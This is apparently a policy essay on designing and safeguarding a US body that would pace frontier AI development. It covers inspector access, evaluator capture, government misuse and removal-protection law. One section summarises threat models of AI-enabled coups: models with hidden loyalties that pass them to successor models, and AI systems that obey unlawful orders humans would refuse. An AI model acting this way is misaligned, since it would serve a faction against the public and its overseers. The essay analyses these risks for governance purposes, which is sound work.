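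A federal rule requires nuclear plants to give the government's resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Amodei wants almost exactly this for AI. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission posts at least two resident inspectors at each working plant. The operator provides their office rent-free and may not warn staff that an inspector is coming.

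Congress could write similar rules for AI developers, but the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, would limit them. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that workplace-safety inspectors need a warrant when an employer refuses to let them in. It has made exceptions for a few closely regulated trades, such as selling guns or alcohol, but AI is not yet one of them. A warrant is not hard to get, because the agency only has to show that it picked the company under a neutral inspection plan. The agency could also ask a judge for the warrant in advance, without telling the company, so that it would not have time to move a forbidden training run. The statute should provide for these advance warrants and, as banking law already does, protect employees who talk to inspectors.

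A legal right of entry doesn't guarantee that inspectors notice a problem or act on it. The 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase did not stop traders in London from losing about $6 billion in 2012. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The supervisors had seen many of the bank's weaknesses but had not forced it to fix them.

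The number of inspectors matters too. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects a team that size to spend most of its time keeping up with the company's documents. Six people can still do useful work on a narrow question, as the reviews of monitoring systems show, but they could not watch how a company uses a million chips.

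### Who pays the evaluators and who picks them

Industry capture means that the regulated companies get the body to serve their interests. Developers can do this without bribery by choosing the examiners, paying them, supplying their tools, or writing the tests.

Critics have accused METR of being too close to Anthropic. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile article in a conservative outlet, cites the New York Post for several personal connections. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, whose leader, Paul Christiano, had once been Amodei's housemate and colleague at OpenAI. The article also links METR and Anthropic to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI catastrophe.

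METR's own history confirms that it began at the Alignment Research Center, and some of its funders, such as Longview Philanthropy, come from effective altruism. The article doesn't cover METR's funding. METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. But it accepts a significant amount of free model use from the companies, which is a real benefit, and it needs their permission to work inside them. Its reviews don't read like favours to Anthropic. If a shared outlook biases METR, it could just as easily make METR overstate the danger, and a regulator averaging risk estimates would also want assessors from outside that circle.

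The case against Accenture, the consulting firm, is stronger. Anthropic named it its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. When the two companies expanded their partnership, Anthropic (2025) also announced a joint business group and training on its Claude models for about 30,000 Accenture staff, so an unwelcome finding could hurt Accenture's own sales. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

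Congress made a similar rule for accountants. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. A rule like that would disqualify Accenture from evaluating Anthropic while the joint business lasted. It would also shrink a very small pool of qualified evaluators, but that seems acceptable in exchange for findings people can trust.

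A ban on side business does not help if the company still picks and pays its evaluator. Assigning evaluators to companies would help, as it did with pollution auditors in Gujarat, but companies resist it. In 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 to have a board assign credit-rating agencies to certain bonds. The final Dodd-Frank Act replaced the immediate mandate with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never set up the system.

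Public ratings of the evaluators would be a milder remedy. The audit board that Sarbanes-Oxley created inspects the biggest accounting firms every year and publishes how many of the audits it checked had serious flaws. A pacing body could do the same by sending its own staff to repeat part of an evaluator's work. Ratings would work better if companies were also assigned their evaluators, because companies that choose their own could use the ratings to find a lenient one.

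Khan raises the simpler possibility that the government could do the inspecting itself. Licensed private assessors make sense when there are too many companies for officials to inspect, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government inspectors would avoid the conflict of interest and could work more easily with classified information. The developers could still pay. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. If five developers split IFP's $84 million equally, each would owe $16.8 million a year. For a company that had just reached the FRONTIER Act's top spending tier, that would be about half a per cent of its annual development budget.

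Funding a regulator through fees is safe only if the companies paying them can't switch to another regulator. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from lenders that could choose who supervised them. The mortgage lender Countrywide switched to it in 2007, shortly before the housing crash, and Congress abolished the office in 2010.

Capture can also happen through the tests. The OpenAI blueprint asks CAISI to develop measures of recursive self-improvement with the developers, using figures the developers supply. Khan thinks this would give companies more lasting influence than the wording of the law would, because whoever defines the measure decides what counts as dangerous. Since CAISI needs the developers' help, Khan proposes that it publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over their content.

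### Pay, recruits and secrets

CAISI will struggle to hire the people it needs. The $195,200 salary in IFP's proposal is the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and IFP would use special authorities to pay senior researchers more. Frontier developers offer several hundred thousand dollars plus shares. In 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, more than the whole annual budget IFP proposes for CAISI. OpenAI's blueprint would give CAISI the flexible hiring rules that Commerce used for its semiconductor programme. Khan notes that those rules make hiring faster but do not close the pay gap.

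Politics can also make hiring harder. Transformer reports that the White House removed CAISI's director, Collin Burns, in April partly because it disliked Anthropic, where Burns had worked. Researchers at other developers may conclude that they too could lose the job because of where they have worked.

Nonprofits have found it easier to raise money. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, nearly five times what CAISI had for the year.

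A pacing body will have to hire most of its experts from the developers, because few other people have worked on frontier models. Federal ethics rules normally bar a new official from matters involving a former employer for a year. If the body oversaw five developers, a recruit from OpenAI would miss about a fifth of the work, the part they knew best. Officials also can't work on matters that affect their shareholdings, so many recruits would have to sell their stock first.

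The blueprint would also bring company researchers into government for temporary tours of duty. Someone who expects to return to a developer in a year has a reason not to upset it. Banking law tries to limit this problem by barring senior examiners, for a year after they leave, from working for a bank they examined. In AI, a year away from the frontier could badly damage a researcher's career, so the same rule would discourage some good people from joining. The government could pay them for that year, which would cost little compared with the rest of the budget.

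Companies worry that evaluators will carry their secrets to rivals. Such leaks could also undermine a pacing body's limits. If every developer learned one company's more efficient training method, all of them could move faster with the same chips, and a compute cap would slow them less than Congress intended.

Nonprofit evaluators already take precautions against leaks. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about a developer's unreleased models, and they refer to the models by codename. Earlier this year, attackers still stole a key that METR used to access public models, and they later probed its systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but a small organisation with desks at two rival developers is an obvious target. Government inspectors face criminal penalties for disclosing trade secrets, and Congress could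 extend those penalties to private evaluators.

In the summer, OpenAI kept the evaluators' devices on its premises as a precaution. That protects secrets well, but if every developer did the same, inspectors would struggle to compare records across companies, which they would need to do to notice, for example, that a supposed customer was buying training data from one developer's models and selling it to another. A public body could keep the raw records on each site and take away only counts of chips, contracts and hours. Those counts would be enough for most checks on compute minimums, but not for checking an age limit.

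## Finding the ways a government could misuse the body

Co-optation means that a government, or a faction in it, uses a pacing body's powers for ends other than pacing. Officials would seldom need new powers for this, because they could misuse the ones the body needs for its job. For example, inspectors who can see a company's chips, contracts and research could use that access for purposes other than checking compliance with a cap. No pacing body exists yet, so the evidence comes from what governments have done with similar powers.

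### Punishing a disfavoured company

A body that can halt training runs has to judge which companies are dangerous. An official could abuse that power by choosing a company first and then looking for a reason to call it dangerous. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the Pentagon had done something very similar with a power over its suppliers. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts the history.

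In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to let the military use its Claude models "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, gave the company three days to drop those too. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

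Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the Pentagon's justification in a four-page memo dated 2 March, which described Anthropic as a hostile party that could tamper with its models during a war. Two days later Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

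The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of what the company had said to the press. On 27 August the judge wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", and ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against protected speech, denied the company a chance to respond first, and broken the law on supply chain risks.

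The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, from 2018, and the company had to challenge that designation in a different court. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one. The 2010 law at issue in California concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the 2018 law covers "any person". The majority had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that a supplier's motives did not matter under the 2018 law. It was enough that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" it might add more.

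The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the government could use this reading against other American suppliers whose restrictions get in its way. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, which the administration opposes. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

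These cases are about what the government buys, and Anthropic could keep developing models throughout. A stop order would do much more harm. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could halt a company for 45 days and then for 90 days at a time. The California judgment came six months after Hegseth's announcement. A company that waited as long for a ruling on a stop order would be halfway through its second 90-day order, unless a judge suspended the order first. In April, the Washington court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation.

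The Pentagon's last argument would also look much more legitimate in a risk assessment. Assessors under a risk cap have good reason to ask whether a company's managers would act on warning signs, and that is largely a question of trust. An official who resented a company could call its managers untrustworthy, and the complaint would look like an ordinary finding.

Legal independence may not help much either. Congress set up the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission to work at some distance from the president. Yet the day after Trump's post, the NRC refused a request to use Claude because of the ban, and the SEC removed Claude within days. Neither agency seems to have hesitated, though changing software is a much smaller matter than punishing a company.

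A president could also use the body against individual opponents, not just companies. In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs and had later advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Deciding who could see nuclear secrets was a proper job for the commission, but its charges included his advice on the hydrogen bomb and old communist associations that the government had known about for years. During the case the FBI listened to his calls with his lawyers. A hearing board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. In June 1954 the commissioners agreed by four to one, a day before the clearance would have expired anyway.

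In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision to revoke his clearance because the commission had broken its own rules. A government could misuse a pacing body in a similar way by withdrawing the clearance of an assessor whose risk estimates were inconvenient. This would let it change who measures the cap without changing the cap itself.

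### Favouring a friendly company

A pacing body also needs the power to grant exceptions, such as letting a company withhold safety research that would reveal how its models work. An official could use this power to favor a friend. The company with a million chips, for example, must use 250,000 of them for published safety research and may use 50,000 for capability research. If a friendly auditor let it keep half of the safety research secret, it could move those 125,000 chips to capability research. With 175,000 chips, its capability research would go almost twice as fast in Gan's model.

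There is less evidence for this route. The nearest recent case is Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports linked him to a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied it directly. Nvidia makes most of the chips that a cap would count, and the government controls its exports. So the president personally tried to influence who runs a company his officials regulate, but this does not show that they relaxed any rule for it.

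Favouritism may be rare, or people may not hear about it. When the government punished Anthropic, the company knew at once and sued within ten days. If the government gave one company an exception, a competitor would have to find out about it before suing, and the research it covered would be secret.

### Exempting the state's own AI projects

Governments usually exempt their armed forces from technology rules. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Governments have decent reasons for this, since a military project can't publish its safety research and many inspectors would lack the clearance to visit. In a pacing regime, though, such an exemption would let the state's own project go on at full speed while everyone else slowed down.

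Suppose an exempt project and the private companies start equally advanced, with the same compute. Under the 70/25/5 split, the companies move at about 45 per cent of their old pace in Gan's model, including spillover from safety research. After 18 months they have made as much progress as they used to make in about eight, and the project is nearly ten months ahead. For comparison, the AI Futures Project puts America's present lead over China at four to eight months.

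Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain why such a lead could be dangerous in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed help from others, who can refuse. In August 1991, for example, Soviet special forces would not storm the Russian parliament for the plotters against Gorbachev, and the coup collapsed. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group would no longer need that consent. The paper describes three ways it could happen:

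- Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are loyal to them personally and not to the law.
- Someone could build a hidden loyalty into a model, which might then pass it on to the models it helps to build.
- A few people could have exclusive access to abilities that help with a coup, such as hacking, weapons design and strategy.

A cap that exempts the government increases all three risks. It gives the government exclusive access by holding other developers back. It also keeps outside inspectors away from the one project where a hidden loyalty, or a model trained to obey one person, would matter most. In his June essay, Amodei warns that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would be more likely to refuse. He is not a neutral source, since the company he runs is in a lawsuit over this use of AI.

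This argument is about what AI might make possible, and no such coup has happened. It also assumes that the state has its own frontier project. At present the US government mostly buys its frontier models from companies, so an exemption would more likely cover a contractor's defence work. The contractor's staff could then apply what they learned to its commercial models, so the exemption would also benefit whichever company won the contract.

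### Using inspection to get models and user data

An auditor checking compute minimums has to verify that the chips reserved for customers serve real customers. To do this, the auditor must see who the customers are and, in doubtful cases, what they ask the AI. Many people tell AI systems about their health, work and politics, so these records would interest the police, the tax authorities and the intelligence agencies. An official who wanted them would only need to argue that a proper audit requires a larger sample.

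Something similar happened in the United States with telephone records. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the September 2001 attacks, let the FBI obtain business records that were "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. From 2006 a secret court accepted the government's argument that nearly all Americans' call records were relevant because some of them might prove relevant later. The public learned of this in 2013 only because Edward Snowden leaked the court's order. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the statute had never allowed this bulk collection, and Congress ended it.

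The AI Futures Project mentions network taps, which would monitor the traffic in a data centre, as one way to audit compute directly. It concedes that a naive version could harm users' privacy but thinks technical measures may reduce the problem. One reader of its proposal argued that the NSA was the agency best suited to the job, and asked whether anyone wanted to give it more power. That is a fair question, although Congress could choose a different agency.

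A government might also want to take the models the body tests. Testing hacking ability requires a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, which is what an intelligence agency would want for its own operations. If the testers worked in the same building, the agency might get the model without having to steal it. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act shows how much officials may want a model without restrictions. In April, while the Pentagon was telling its offices to remove Anthropic's products, news reports cited in the California case said the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had started using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

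### Turning safety tests into control of speech

Anyone who tests models has to decide which answers count as bad. Instructions for making a nerve agent are an easy case, but a government can extend the definition to political content, as China has. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values", and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. By the end of 2024, 302 services had done so.

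A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks that the assessment covers. They include discrimination, breaches of privacy and theft of trade secrets, but the first group concerns subversion, harm to national unity and other threats to the state. A developer must sample at least 1,000 of the model's answers, and at least 90 per cent must be acceptable. The developer must also keep a list of questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. Because one registration covers all these risks, an official can delay a model over its political answers and cite security as the reason.

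Nothing like this exists in American law. The closest thing is a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed on 1 July 2026. The FTC argues that a company may be illegally deceiving consumers if it distorts a model's answers to pursue undisclosed "ideological objectives". Trump had ordered the statement in an executive order aimed at state AI laws, and the FTC cited Colorado's AI law as one cause of such distortion.

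The proposal contains a sensible idea. Users would want to know if a company had secretly built a model to push them towards a party or a product, and a company that disclosed its aims would presumably be safe. But someone has to decide which answers are distorted, and according to PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem*, the FTC has no test to tell deliberate steering from an honest mistake. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government is not allowed to make itself the arbiter of truth.

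The FTC's membership strengthens the objection. By law, no more than three of its five commissioners may come from one party, but it now has only two members, both Republicans, because Trump dismissed the two Democrats in 2025. According to Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*, the dismissals gave the White House more control over regulators. The FTC had not finalised its policy by early September, and there is no sign that it has since.

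The FTC has to take a company to court after the fact, but a pacing body that tests models before release could delay the ones it disliked by taking longer to test them. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said officials had checked Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which suggests they may interpret safety tests loosely. A Cato Institute essay warns that any administration could use today's undefined powers against a company it thought "too woke" or guilty of spreading misinformation.

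A government can pressure companies effectively with a power it never uses. American television stations need a federal licence, originally because broadcast frequencies are limited. In September 1972, while the Washington Post was reporting on Watergate, President Nixon was recorded telling aides that the paper would have "damnable, damnable problems" renewing the licences of its owner's television stations. In December his telecommunications adviser, Clay Whitehead, offered stations longer licences but warned that they would have to answer at renewal for "ideological plugola" in the networks' news.

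Within weeks, rival groups, some with ties to Nixon, had challenged the licences of the company's two Florida stations. Nobody has proved that the White House organised the challenges. The company kept both licences, but defending them cost more than $1 million, and its share price fell by about half. The newspaper carried on reporting. An AI developer in the same position could avoid this pressure by changing a few of its model's answers, and nobody outside would notice.

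### Making emergency powers permanent

A pacing body has to be able to act before it has proof, so any serious statute will include an emergency power. Officials may keep renewing it by saying that the danger continues, and if the evidence is classified, nobody else can check. Presidents have kept dozens of emergencies going under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Congress set section 215 of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then kept extending it until 2020.

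Judges are also reluctant to interfere while an emergency lasts. When the Washington court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation in April, it weighed what it called the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing military technology during an active conflict. According to the case history in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court sped up the case in return, but the decision still took more than five months.

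A long-lasting cap is not necessarily an abuse, because the danger from AI may last. A government would also face strong pressure to lift a domestic cap, because Chinese companies would catch up after about a year, by the AI Futures Project's estimate. That pressure would be much weaker if the cap exempted the state's own projects, because a president could use them to stay ahead of China while everyone else remained capped.

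### Whether uniform rules are harder to abuse

The AI Futures Project argues that the type of cap affects how easily a government can misuse it. Compute minimums apply equally to every frontier company, so a government can't use them to punish one it dislikes. A company could still bribe officials to overlook a breach, but someone else could check the chip counts. A risk cap depends on the assessors' judgement, and nobody can prove that a judgement was biased. The group still prefers a well-run risk cap to the other options, despite this weakness.

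The group's rule that each assessor's estimates carry the same weight for every company gives only limited protection against favouritism. Suppose one assessor puts company A's monthly risk at 0.4 per cent and company B's at 1.5, while a second puts A at 1.8 and B at 0.6. With equal weights, both companies average a little over 1 per cent, and both must slow down. If the first assessor has three quarters of the weight, A's average is 0.75 per cent and B's is 1.28, so only B must slow down. If the second has three quarters, only A must slow down. An official who had seen the estimates could therefore choose weights that favoured one company and still apply the same weights to both.

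Compute minimums leave less room for this kind of misuse, but still some. A 70 per cent customer share is easy for a company that already uses 65 per cent of its chips for customers. A company with a million chips that uses 20 per cent of them for customers would have to find customers for another 500,000 or leave them idle. An official who knew these figures could choose a percentage that hurt a particular company. Someone must also decide who counts as a customer, and that ruling could settle whether a search company that puts AI answers in its own search results meets the rule. Officials can also audit one company every week and another once a year.

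The two rulings on Anthropic are a rough test of the argument. In California, the law required the Pentagon to identify an adversary, consider milder measures and put its reasons in writing before acting. Officials did not meet these conditions and conceded procedural errors, which helped Anthropic win. In Washington, the case depended on whether a fear about the future was reasonable, and the judges deferred to the Pentagon. Checkable conditions made the abuse possible to prove, though they did not prevent it. I would not rely heavily on this, since there are only two rulings and the full court may still overturn the second.

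The argument also covers only some kinds of misuse. The ranking nearly reverses for users' privacy, because compute minimums are the cap that gives auditors a reason to look at customers.

| Cap | Targeting or favouring a company | Private information exposed | Excuse to judge a model's opinions | Making it permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute minimums | Hard, except through exceptions and definitions | Customers' identities and some of their use | None | Fairly easy, as officials revise the percentages |
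| Age limit | Moderate: auditors decide what counts as AI research | Staff's daily work | None | Easy, but costs little if AI improves slowly |
| Temporary pause | Moderate: the start date helps whoever has just finished a model | Little: what each chip is running | None | Easy, and very costly |
| Maximum risk | Easy | Models, plans and internal disputes | Some, if "risk" includes persuasion or misinformation | Easy |

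Taking the columns together, compute minimums look hardest to abuse, followed by the age limit, the pause and the risk cap. The order of the age limit and the pause is debatable, because a pause gives officials few decisions to make, but the decision to end it is worth a fortune to every company waiting. The AI Futures Project is right that compute minimums are the hardest to abuse and the risk cap the easiest, but wrong to claim that a government has no way to use compute rules against a company it dislikes.

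### Whether having no body is safer

There are two replies to the argument that Congress should not create the body because a government could misuse it. The first is that the government already coerces AI companies without one. The Pentagon used purchasing law against Anthropic in February, and Commerce used export rules in June. Michael, who wrote the March memo justifying the designation, is now vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force. According to the Cato essay, he has said that the government would probably impose export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate".

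The record supports this reply, since Anthropic lost federal business and, for 19 days, its best products even though no pacing body existed. Without rules, officials' motives are also harder to judge. In an essay for Persuasion, Fukuyama saw the February designation as political punishment and the turn to regulation in June as the work of serious security officials. He may be right, but he had to infer it. The Cato essay goes too far when it says that companies cannot get the courts to examine such decisions, because Anthropic did so in California and won.

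But the reply shows only that a government can do harm without a pacing body, not that creating one would reduce the harm. In February the government could stop buying from Anthropic and try to scare its own contractors away from the company. It could not stop Anthropic from training a model, and Anthropic launched Mythos in April. A pacing body would give the same officials the power to stop training. They might misuse it less often than they misuse export controls, because a statute could set conditions for a court to check, but each misuse would harm a company far more.

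The second reply is that leaving AI development unpaced also concentrates power, but in companies. Amodei makes this point, citing the American monopolies of the late nineteenth century and the East India Company, which came to rule much of India. He doubts that either governments or companies can safely be trusted with powerful AI on their own. *AI-Enabled Coups* covers company executives as well as heads of state, so its argument supports both the objection and this reply.

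There is some evidence on companies, though less of it. In April Anthropic decided by itself which organisations could use Mythos. Senator Warner, alarmed by what the model had done to the NSA's systems, said "thank God it was Anthropic" and worried about a less ethical chief executive. Hegseth exaggerated when he complained that Anthropic wanted a veto over the military, since the company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, let alone stop it. But he was partly right, because unelected private executives were setting limits on what an elected government could do with an important weapon.

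An age limit that also applied to the state would do the most to reduce both dangers. It would let outsiders use a new model first, making it harder for developers and government laboratories to get exclusive access. The other caps slow companies down but don't make them share anything, except that compute minimums make them share their safety research.

The risk of government coercion depends largely on whether a new law replaces the improvised powers or adds to them. The FRONTIER Act would do some of each. Section 8 would rule out another improvised ban on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, but the bill would probably leave alone the purchasing laws under which the Pentagon called Anthropic a supply chain risk.

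## Building in protection against misuse

Safeguards in a new law have to work even when the president is the one misusing the body. For most of the past century, Congress relied mainly on giving sensitive powers to officials whom the president could not freely dismiss. The Supreme Court largely ended that option in June 2026.

### Commissions and the power to dismiss

A multi-member commission is led by several people, usually five, who decide by vote. Their terms end in different years, so a new president inherits most of them, and the law often bars more than three from belonging to one party. Removal protection lets the president dismiss a member only for stated causes, such as neglect of duty. A president who wanted such a commission to punish a company would have to persuade people he had not chosen and could not fire for refusing. But five people take longer to decide than one, and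 voters can't easily tell whom to blame for a bad decision.

Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025 without claiming any of the causes in the statute, telling them that keeping them did not fit his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued, and in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) six Supreme Court justices sided with the president. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected commissioners from such dismissals. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss anyone exercising it for him. His examples of that power were writing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing for penalties. A body that set a cap on AI development and fined developers for exceeding it would use similar powers, so the president could almost certainly dismiss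 its members at will.

The Federal Reserve is the main exception. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court ruled for a Fed governor whom Trump had tried to fire. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reads that decision as upholding the governors' protection because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes a narrower ruling, that the administration had not let the governor argue her case. Neither reading helps a pacing body much. The Fed's tradition goes back to the national banks of the early republic, and AI regulation has no comparable history. Putting the body inside the Fed probably would not work either, because Congress housed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau there and the Court still let the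 president dismiss its director in 2020.

The Supreme Court left room for independent bodies that exercise no executive power, such as ones that investigate and inform Congress. Congress could therefore protect the people who test models, count chips and estimate risks, though not the people who issue stop orders. But the protected staff's estimates could not bind anyone. In 1986 the Court struck down a budget law that required the president to make spending cuts worked out by the Comptroller General, whom only Congress can remove. A protected office could give a judge evidence about a model, but its finding probably could not trigger a stop order automatically.

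The Court also did not decide whether the president can directly dismiss officials whom agency heads appoint. The Congressional Research Service thinks the ruling may put the job protection of ordinary civil servants, who would include inspectors, in doubt.

When the Court strikes down removal protection, it normally deletes that clause and leaves the agency's other powers in place. If a statute gave a protected commission the power to stop training runs, the president could therefore end up controlling that power. Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, pointed out that Congress might need a veto-proof majority to take such powers back. A fallback clause could prevent this by ending the power to issue stop orders if a court struck down the members' protection. But any developer who disliked the orders would then have a reason to challenge the protection in court, and after *Slaughter*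 it would probably win. It makes more sense to design the body as if the president can dismiss everyone who runs it.

Voting rules are more durable. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could still require a quorum or a supermajority. Suppose a stop order needs four votes out of five, and two members come from outside the president's party. The president's three members can't issue the order alone. If he dismisses the other two, the remaining three still can't issue it until the Senate confirms a replacement. He could, however, use dismissals to stop the commission from acting.

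Requiring a minimum number of votes to act protects companies from punishment, but it also lets a president disable a cap he dislikes by removing commissioners. The Federal Election Commission needs four votes to act, and in 2025, after Trump removed one member and others left, it had too few members to open an enforcement case. Congress could limit the damage by writing the first cap into the statute and requiring four votes to loosen it. The cap would then stay in force even if the commission were empty, although nobody would be there to punish a breach.

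### Limits on the decision itself

A list of risks in the statute stops officials from treating a model's politics as a danger. ARI would write its five kinds of risk into law and let the regulator add others but never remove one. That guards against an administration that wants to favour the industry, but less against one that wants to police speech, which could add "misinformation". One of the five, harmful manipulation, is meant for large influence operations, particularly by foreign states, but a hostile official might apply it to a model that criticises the government persuasively. A tighter statute would let officials study manipulation but not issue a stop order because of it, and only Congress could add new grounds for stop orders. Officials would then be unable to stop a danger that Congress had not foreseen.

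Published thresholds that apply to every company make it harder for officials to pick a target first and find a reason later, because anyone can compare the target with its competitors. Officials could still draw a threshold to fit one company, such as a customer share that only one developer misses. If new thresholds took effect only after 90 days, the target would have time to adjust or sue. That delay would be dangerous in an emergency, so it should apply to routine changes, not to stop orders.

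Written reasons help most when officials have to give them as they make the decision. Under a principle the Supreme Court laid down in 1943, judges assess an agency's decision on the reasons it originally gave, so its lawyers can't supply better ones later. In 2019 the Court stopped the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census because the department's stated reason appeared contrived. Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation three days before the date on the memo that justified it. A pacing statute could void any order issued without written reasons, and put secret evidence in an annex for the judge and for company lawyers with security clearances. Sorting secret from public material might take officials a day.

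Exceptions need the same treatment, because competitors can't challenge favouritism they don't know about. A public register could list each company's exception, how many chips it covers and when it ends, without describing the research. The statute could then let competitors challenge an exception in court.

### Going to court

The president can't dismiss a federal judge, so *Slaughter* leaves court approval intact. Approval before an order would protect companies best, but it could take days in an emergency. Under ARI's proposal, only senior officials named in the statute could issue an emergency order, and they would go to court straight afterwards. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless they had asked a court to extend it. If they had, it would stay in force while the court ruled on a fast schedule, but lapse if the court missed a fixed deadline. To uphold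 the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

This puts the burden on the government. When Commerce banned Fable, Anthropic would have had to sue to get it back. Under ARI's rule, officials would have to produce their evidence within three days. The standard is also stricter than the one in the Washington case, where reasonable fear was enough.

Officials could evade the rule by letting an order lapse and issuing another on the fourth day, so the statute should forbid a second order on the same facts. Deadlines like this also tend to get longer. In 1978 Congress let investigators start emergency wiretaps on suspected spies if they applied to a court within 24 hours. It extended the limit to 72 hours in 2001 and to seven days in 2008.

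A model may be dangerous even when there is little evidence of it. METR, for example, was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk from misaligned models at Anthropic. A judge who insists on substantial evidence will therefore sometimes allow the release of a model that officials rightly considered dangerous.

### Watching the body and ending its powers

Inspectors general are officials who investigate waste and abuse inside their own agency and report to both its head and Congress. One could find out whether auditors had passed customer records to the police. But the president can usually dismiss them. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 in one night without the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

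The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, is a sturdier choice. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves for 15 years. The GAO can't order a pacing body to do anything, but it can tell lawmakers if officials inspected one company forty times and its competitors twice. Regular reports from the pacing body would provide some of the same information, though officials who were abusing their powers would probably send them late or leave things out.

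Splitting powers between agencies also protects less than it seems to, because a president who can dismiss both heads controls both agencies. Splitting them between branches of government works better. An office that answers to Congress could do the measuring, the executive could issue orders, and a court could review them. Within the body, fixing the assessors' weights a year before anyone sees the estimates would also give some protection, because officials could not then choose weights to make a particular company slow down.

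A sunset clause ends a power unless Congress and the president agree to renew it. Without one, opponents need a new law to end the power, and the president can veto that law. ARI would end its whole regime after nine years, with a GAO review of each function first. Nine years is a long time to leave an emergency power in place, six times the AI Futures Project's 18-month danger period. A one-year limit on emergency powers would be a better check. The cap itself needs a longer term, or developers could wait for it to expire.

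| Safeguard | Abuse it mainly blocks | Main cost | If the president can dismiss the members |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of risks in the statute | Judging a model's opinions | Misses unforeseen dangers | Survives |
| Published, uniform thresholds | Singling out a company | Companies aim just below them | Survives, though officials can change the numbers |
| Written reasons | Invented justifications | Hours or a day per order | Survives |
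| Court approval | Long, baseless stop orders | May free a dangerous model | Survives |
| Reports to Congress | Secret favours and orders | Staff time, possible leaks | Partly survives |
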